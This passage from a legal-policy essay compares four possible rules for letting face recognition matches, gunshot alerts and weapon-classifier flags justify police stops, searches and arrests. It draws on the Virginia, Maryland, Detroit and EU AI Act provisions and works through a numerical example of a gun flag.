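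In face recognition cases, the software may never come up in court. The ACLU's brief in *Tolbert* cites at least 14 known wrongful arrests that followed mistaken face matches, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) also reports more than a dozen. Other people arrested this way may never have learned that a face recognition search led police to them. Tolbert found out only because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the search.

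Prosecutors can also avoid a test of accuracy by keeping the match out of the trial. Tolbert asked for a *Daubert* hearing, at which a judge examines whether a scientific method is sound enough for expert testimony. Police had already used the match to get the warrant, but the state replied that it would not offer any face recognition evidence to the jury, and the judge held no hearing.

In a civil suit, a judge who grants immunity can hold that the law was unclear at the time of the arrest without deciding whether the arrest was lawful. A judge who refuses it, as Meredith did, decides only that the allegations describe a clear violation. Either way, the question is what a reasonable officer would have done with the match. Evidence about error rates bears on that question, but an officer who ignored his own department's policy can lose even without such evidence. Under Florence's policy,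 Kilmer was already supposed to treat matches as leads.

A few courts have discussed accuracy directly. Nebraska's Supreme Court held ShotSpotter reliable in *State v. Hill* (2014), and the Florida court in *J.A.R.* accepted the company's error rate. In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), a wrongful-arrest case, a federal judge in Michigan wrote that face recognition searches "may be fundamentally unreliable" because of flaws in the technology and operators' mistakes. That wording leaves the question open and does not distinguish good software from bad. It is hard to reconcile with NIST's results for the best algorithms on good photographs, but more consistent with Detroit's searches of poor stills.

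In 2020 Flaum expected that a court would have to settle ShotSpotter's reliability when a stop rested on an alert alone. Osorio's claim is close to that case, with a face recognition match in place of the alert, and Meredith did not need an error rate to let it proceed. His rule, as reported, makes no exception for accurate software. If other courts adopt it, a vendor's excellent test results would not help justify an arrest until police had found other evidence.

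## Choosing a rule for AI flags

Judge Meredith's rule in Osorio's case, that a face match alone cannot justify an arrest, is one of several that a court or legislature could adopt. Most proposals for AI flags come close to one of these four:

- The certificate rule extends the *Harris* presumption to software. If an independent tester has certified the system, the judge presumes that its flag provides probable cause, and the defendant may rebut this.
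- The field-record rule grants the presumption only if the police log what they find after each flag, disclose the log, and achieve a stated level of precision.
- The lead-only rule lets police investigate a flag, but never treats it as sufficient without corroboration.
- The explanation rule forbids police to rely on a flag unless somebody can explain why the system raised it.

Some campaigners would reject all of these rules for face recognition. When the ACLU of Ohio announced its brief in *Tolbert*, Sidney Thaxter of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) said that the technology has "no place in the justice system". Legislators have mostly written rules for face recognition, and most of those described below are versions of the lead-only rule.

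### Virginia's certificate

The best argument for the certificate rule is consistency. A court presumes that a dog's alert is reliable after a test with perhaps ten hidden samples, while NIST tests face recognition on millions of photographs, so it seems odd to trust the dog and not the software. Courts can also use a certificate from the first day a detector is in use, before it has a field record.

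The rule's main weakness is that a certificate contains no base rate, so flags from the same certified system may usually be right in one place and usually wrong in another. The presumption is rebuttable, so a defendant can raise the base rate himself. But this is a weak safeguard when a camera scans everyone who walks past, because only the police know how many of its flags turned up nothing.

In *Harris* the federal government wanted judges to defer even more to dog certifiers than Kagan did. Face recognition vendors like independent testing but have been more cautious about what conclusions to draw from it. *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (Security Industry Association, 2022) describes evaluation by NIST as something "many deem essential" to getting good software. Yet Clearview AI, the company whose software picked out Tolbert, puts a disclaimer on its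 search results that they are not a reliable identification. A vendor that asked for the presumption would have to give up the protection of such a disclaimer.

Virginia came closest to the certificate rule, but only for deciding which software police could use. Until 1 July 2026, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, the Code of Virginia's section on the State Police, allowed only software that NIST had evaluated. The algorithm needed "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant NIST datasets and "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors had to supply new NIST results every year. The section also applied an unusually strict lead-only rule to the software's output. A match "shall not be included in an affidavit to establish probable cause" for a warrant, although a defendant could use one as evidence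 of innocence.

The 98 per cent test had a serious gap. It measured how often software found the right person (the true positive rate), but the section set no limit on false matches. Software that returned the right face along with those of 19 innocent people for every photograph could pass. The requirement of minimal variation might have caught differences in false matches between groups, but the section did not define "minimal". *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, a critique in a Georgetown law journal, objected that software could qualify on a single set of data and raised the concern that the bill's shortcomings would harm people of colour most.

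Two summaries of the law overstated how strict the test was. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), written to train prosecutors and police, describes it as requiring 98 per cent "across all demographic groups". Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* describes a maximum error rate of 2 per cent regardless of group. The code required neither, so a judge who relied on either summary would have given the certificate too much credit.

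Nobody found out how the rule would work in court. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024, although three of 154 departments said in a survey that they had used it. Two had not reported it in order to protect investigations, and one did not know it had to report. The State Police had suitable software until March 2024 but reported no searches. The most common reasons departments gave for not considering the technology were a lack of money and never having thought of it. Only eight mentioned difficulty with the state's policy or reporting requirements, so it would be wrong to conclude that the strict rules put the police off.

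Legislators let the 2022 act expire on 1 July 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, the Code of Virginia's section on campus police, a 2021 ban then came back into effect. Campus police may not buy or deploy the technology unless a statute expressly authorises it. The 2021 legislation also covered local police, so the same restriction should now apply to them. Virginia has therefore moved from requiring a certificate to something close to a prohibition. Biometric Update, citing the Virginia Mercury, attributed the 2022 rewrite partly to six lobbyists hired by Clearview AI.

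### Counting what officers find

The field-record rule would give the judge the system's precision where the police use it, which a certificate leaves out. Its closest supporters are the legal scholars Crespo, who wants judges to assess a dog's alert by its success rate, and Goldberg, who wants a minimum percentage. Defence lawyers have asked for something related. NACDL's *Facial Recognition Primer* argues that such a method is valid only if tests establish its error rates under the conditions of real investigations, and that no study had done so for police face searches. NACDL wants realistic tests more than logs, but a log would help to provide the evidence.

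One objection is that a required level would reward police for pointing detectors at places where crime is common. The same classifier might pass at a station where many people carry guns and fail in a quiet suburb. This is the right legal result, because a search in the suburb is less likely to find a gun. But the rule would concentrate stops on the innocent people who use the station, so a legislature would also have to control where police put the cameras. Kerr's objection to quantifying probable cause applies too, since a judge who sees that the log meets the required level may stop asking what else the police know.

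The more practical difficulty is collecting enough flags to estimate a system's accuracy. If 40 of 100 flags led to a gun, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent, and a smaller log would leave a wider range. Weapon scanners and gunshot detectors can produce a hundred flags in days, but face searches may not. BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, only one of which produced a lead. At that rate a hundred searches would take eleven years, and the vendor would have replaced the software several times by then. A new system could run on the lead-only rule until it had enough results, but a police force that uses face recognition sparingly would stay under that rule indefinitely.

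None of the laws described here adopts the field-record rule, although two require almost enough data for it. Virginia's act required each force to publish its searches, the number that returned candidates, the leads its examiners offered, and the cases closed as a result. Maryland requires annual counts of searches and of matches that led to further investigation. Neither state requires a count of the leads that pointed to the wrong person. Adding that count to each report would allow a rough estimate of precision.

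### What counts as corroboration

The lead-only rule deals with low base rates without requiring anyone to calculate them, because a phone record or similar evidence rules out most lookalikes. Getting that evidence may take the police a day, but an innocent man can lose his job over a wrong arrest. The rule is also the easiest for opposing groups to accept, since vendors and police already label results as leads. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) calls results "investigative leads" that need further investigation before anyone treats them as an identification. Among scholars, Rich argues for a similar limit on predictive programs.

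Prosecutors have been less willing to accept a lead-only rule. FastDemocracy's *Criminal Procedure*, a page tracking a 2023 Maryland bill that preceded the current law, lists witnesses from the state's attorneys' offices of Baltimore County and Prince George's County against the bill and one from the Office of the Public Defender in favour. It does not give their reasons, but one plausible reason for the prosecutors' opposition is that the rule treats an excellent system and a poor one alike. More than 99 per cent of the alerts from London's cameras were correct, yet the rule would give them no more weight than a name from a blurred still.

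People whom the rule was supposed to protect have raised a more damaging objection. In 2024 California legislators considered a bill, AB 1814, that would have forbidden police to use a facial recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause. Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading* reports that three wrongly arrested Black men thought it too weak. One of them, Robert Williams, said that the Detroit police had met the bill's requirements in his case and that this had not protected him. Detectives had put his photograph in a lineup, and a shop employee who had seen only the security video picked him, so the match was no longer their only evidence.

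Calling a match a lead does not solve this by itself. The ACLU of Maryland pointed out that Detroit's 2019 policy already described a match as an investigative lead and not a positive identification. Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff after a false match in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The best reply to Williams is to define corroboration more strictly. A useful test is whether the evidence would still point to the suspect if the software had returned a different lookalike. A phone record placing him at the scene would meet this test, but a witness picking him from a lineup built around the match would not, since the match is the reason he was in the lineup.

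### Detroit and Maryland

Detroit now has a rule that meets this test. The settlement of Williams's lawsuit, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), requires the city to enforce a police directive on face recognition. Under the directive, police must establish probable cause "using legally authorized methods other than Facial Recognition". If they have only a match "in combination with a lineup identification", they need "additional independent reliable evidence" before they request a warrant or make an arrest.

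Under the settlement, investigators also need an independent reason to put the person in a lineup. They may not use a photograph from the face search, may show the lineup only to eyewitnesses, and may not tell witnesses about the software. Current policy allows face searches only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion. Williams was suspected of stealing from a shop, so the policy would not allow the search that led to his arrest.

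Detroit's directive is also meant to prevent what happened in *Tolbert*, where the issuing judge never learned of the software. Officers must attach the face search report to any request for a warrant against a person named in it. The report must show the original image and any edits, and include a warning that every result is false if the suspect has no photograph in the database. Virginia had instead kept the match out of the affidavit, which stopped the police from relying on the software but may also have kept the judge from learning how they came to suspect the person.

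The Detroit rule is still only a police directive. An officer who breaks it risks dismissal, and Williams can ask the court to enforce the settlement until June 2028. Defendants in other cases are not parties to the settlement, and breaking department policy does not usually make a search unconstitutional. Detroit police told BridgeDetroit that they had no figures for arrests or convictions that followed a face search. They have finished the audit of past cases that the settlement required, but could not immediately provide its findings. If the city publishes the findings, they may show how often police had independent evidence before an arrest.

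After the change, police searches fell from 28 in 2024 to nine in 2025. The department attributes the fall to the new policy. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed it but said the number "should be zero".

Maryland's rule is more useful to defendants because it is a statute. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), in force since October 2024, provides that a face search result "may not serve as the sole basis to establish probable cause" and needs support from "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification". The state may use a result to support a warrant application or at a preliminary hearing, but may not introduce it at trial. The act limits face searches to listed crimes, forbids live identification, and requires a trained person to verify each result. If police break these limits on use, the court must generally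 exclude the result and any evidence derived from it.

The words "establishing probable cause" can be read in two ways. If the other evidence must establish probable cause alone, the match adds nothing and Maryland's rule is as strict as Detroit's. If the match and the other evidence can establish it together, modest independent evidence may be enough. The second reading fits the act better, because the legislature would have had little reason to let a judge consider a match that could never make a difference.

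It is also unclear whether a lineup built from a face match counts as independent evidence. According to Government Technology, the state police's model policy did not settle the question, although the ACLU of Maryland had asked for protections before the policy's release. The act forbids police to tell a witness that software picked out a suspect. This removes one source of influence, but the lineup still includes the person the software picked for resembling the culprit.

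Maryland also does not require disclosure of everything an expert would want. The state must name each system and database and hand over the results that led to further investigation. If police pursued one of ten candidates, the defence may never see the other nine, even if the software ranked some of them higher. The vendors' trade body titled its summary of the act *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), and Michael Berman suggests in *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (2026) that the act's principles could guide courts well outside its scope. Detroit's directive is the better model for deciding what counts as corroboration.

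### The weaker wording elsewhere

Several other laws require only that police have more than a match. Under Maine's 2021 law, a face search result by itself is not probable cause to arrest or search someone, according to the ACLU of Maine. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly in its 2025–26 session would provide that results "shall not serve as the sole basis" for probable cause for an arrest or search warrant. Read literally, such wording allows police to meet the requirement by adding weak or tainted evidence to the match.

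The European Union's AI Act has the same difficulty. It generally bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three narrow exceptions (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). When an exception applies, Article 5(3) forbids any decision with "an adverse legal effect" on a person "based solely on the output" of the system (text reproduced by Prighter). Article 26(10) has a matching rule for searches of recorded images and also bars untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person (myctrl.tools, *Article 26(10)*). The ban on live identification has applied since February 2025, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 26(10), to December 2027 at the earliest (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

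"Adverse legal effect" is broader than probable cause and could cover a brief detention as well as an arrest. The weak point is "solely", because the wording does not settle whether an officer adds enough of his own opinion by glancing at two faces and agreeing with the software.

Detroit has also applied the lead-only rule to gunshot alerts. The Detroit Police Department (2025) tells its officers that they "shall not arrest solely on a ShotSpotter notification" and that an alert alone does not authorize them to enter a home. Neither limit covers street stops, so neither would have affected the stop in *Foster*.

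| Law or policy | Operative words | Rule it adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, until 1 July 2026 | "at least 98 percent true positives"; a match "shall not be included in an affidavit" | Certificate required to use the software, then a strict lead-only rule for warrants |
| Virginia, campus police since 1 July 2026 | no purchase or use unless "expressly authorized by statute" | None of the four, since it is a ban by default |
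| Maryland, since October 2024 | "additional, independently obtained evidence" | Lead-only |
| Detroit, face recognition, since 2024 | "methods other than Facial Recognition" | Lead-only, in its strictest form |
| Detroit, gunshot alerts | "shall not arrest solely on a ShotSpotter notification" | Lead-only for arrests |
| EU AI Act | no adverse decision "based solely on the output" | Lead-only, in a weak form |

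### Demanding an explanation

None of these laws adopts the explanation rule, which has its clearest support among scholars, particularly Brennan-Marquez. The rule could expose improper grounds for a flag that a judge could not detect from a success rate alone. For example, a weapon detector might be right 60 per cent of the time and still react partly to the hooded tops that teenagers wear in one neighbourhood.

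If a court applied the rule strictly, it would also exclude the dog, since nobody can explain why Aldo sat down on one occasion and not another. Vendors could add software that writes plausible reasons, but tests of language models have shown that such reasons can leave out what influenced the answer. A supporter's best reply is to propose a more modest rule, under which the police would have to produce what the system examined, show what the flag refers to, and disclose anything that might have misled it. Detroit already requires its examiners to list features of the photograph that may make a result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. The list explains the conditions of the search but not the software's calculation, and a judge can use it without understanding neural networks.

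### One gun flag under four rules

Suppose a city points a camera with a weapon classifier at the entrance to a station where carrying a gun is a crime. An independent laboratory has certified that the classifier flags 95 per cent of visible guns and raises a false alarm for one unarmed person in 1,000. According to the police log, officers found a gun after only 10 per cent of its flags.

Both figures can be correct. If a million people walk past and 117 have a visible gun, the classifier flags about 111 of them and about 1,000 people without one. About nine in ten flags are then wrong, even though the classifier's certification results look excellent.

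The classifier flags an object that a man is putting into his rucksack. Nothing else about him seems suspicious. Two officers stop him and open the bag without having looked at the image, and they find a pistol.

Under the certificate rule, the judge presumes probable cause, so the search is lawful unless the man rebuts the presumption. The stop is lawful too, since it needs less suspicion. If he gets the log, most judges in the surveys described earlier would find a 10 per cent chance too low for a search, though Judge Boggs might not. The stop is a closer question, because no court has fixed a percentage for reasonable suspicion, and some judges would accept one chance in ten of a gun in a station. Whether the search is upheld therefore depends largely on whether the defence sees the log.

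Under the field-record rule, the judge considers the log from the start. If the required level were 40 per cent, the classifier would fail and the state would get no presumption. The state has no other evidence, so the search would be unlawful. If the legislature had set a separate level for stops, the lawfulness of the stop would depend on that level. If it had not, the judge would have to decide whether one chance in ten is enough, as under the certificate rule.

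The lead-only rule also makes the search unlawful, because the officers had no corroboration. But a rule worded like Maryland's limits only probable cause, so it leaves the stop to the ordinary test. This matters a great deal for guns, because officers who reasonably suspect during a lawful stop that a person is armed and dangerous may pat down his outer clothing, and courts often let them feel a bag within his reach. If they feel a pistol, they have their own evidence from touch and can then open the bag. Better-trained officers could have reached the same pistol lawfully by following that order. The rule would prevent that only if it covered stops too.

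Under a strict explanation rule, both the stop and the search are unlawful because nobody can say why the network scored this object as a gun. Under the modest version, the police produce the saved image. If it shows something shaped like a pistol, the flag counts as evidence, but the judge still has to decide whether it justifies the stop or the search. If it shows an umbrella, both the stop and the search are unlawful.

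| Rule | The stop | The search of the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Lawful, unless the defence gets the log and the judge finds 10 per cent too low | Lawful if nobody produces the log, probably unlawful if somebody does |
| Field record | Depends on the level set for stops | Unlawful |
| Lead-only, worded like Maryland's | Depends on the ordinary test for reasonable suspicion | Unlawful on the flag alone, possibly lawful after a pat-down |
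| Strict explanation | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Now suppose that 60 per cent of logged flags lead to a gun. The stop and the search become lawful under the certificate and field-record rules. The lead-only rule still forbids the search without corroboration, and the strict explanation rule still forbids both. Neither of those two rules gives a police force a legal advantage for using a more accurate detector. The field-record rule does, while the certificate rule gives an advantage for a better laboratory score, which may not mean better accuracy in the field.

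Adding a human reviewer would change the result and cost less than new software. Suppose an officer checks every image first, rejects four in five of the false flags and mistakenly rejects one in ten of the true ones. Of 100 flags, 27 would remain, and nine of those would lead to a gun. Precision would rise from 10 to 33 per cent, which would make the stop much easier to defend but would still fall short of a 40 per cent level for the search. Under the lead-only rule, seeing the man's hand on a pistol grip would count as corroboration, but a second look at the same image should not, because the officer may make the same mistake as the software.

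For every man with a pistol, the officers stop about nine people without one, who will probably never get a suppression hearing. Of the four rules, only the field-record rule requires the police to count the people without pistols.
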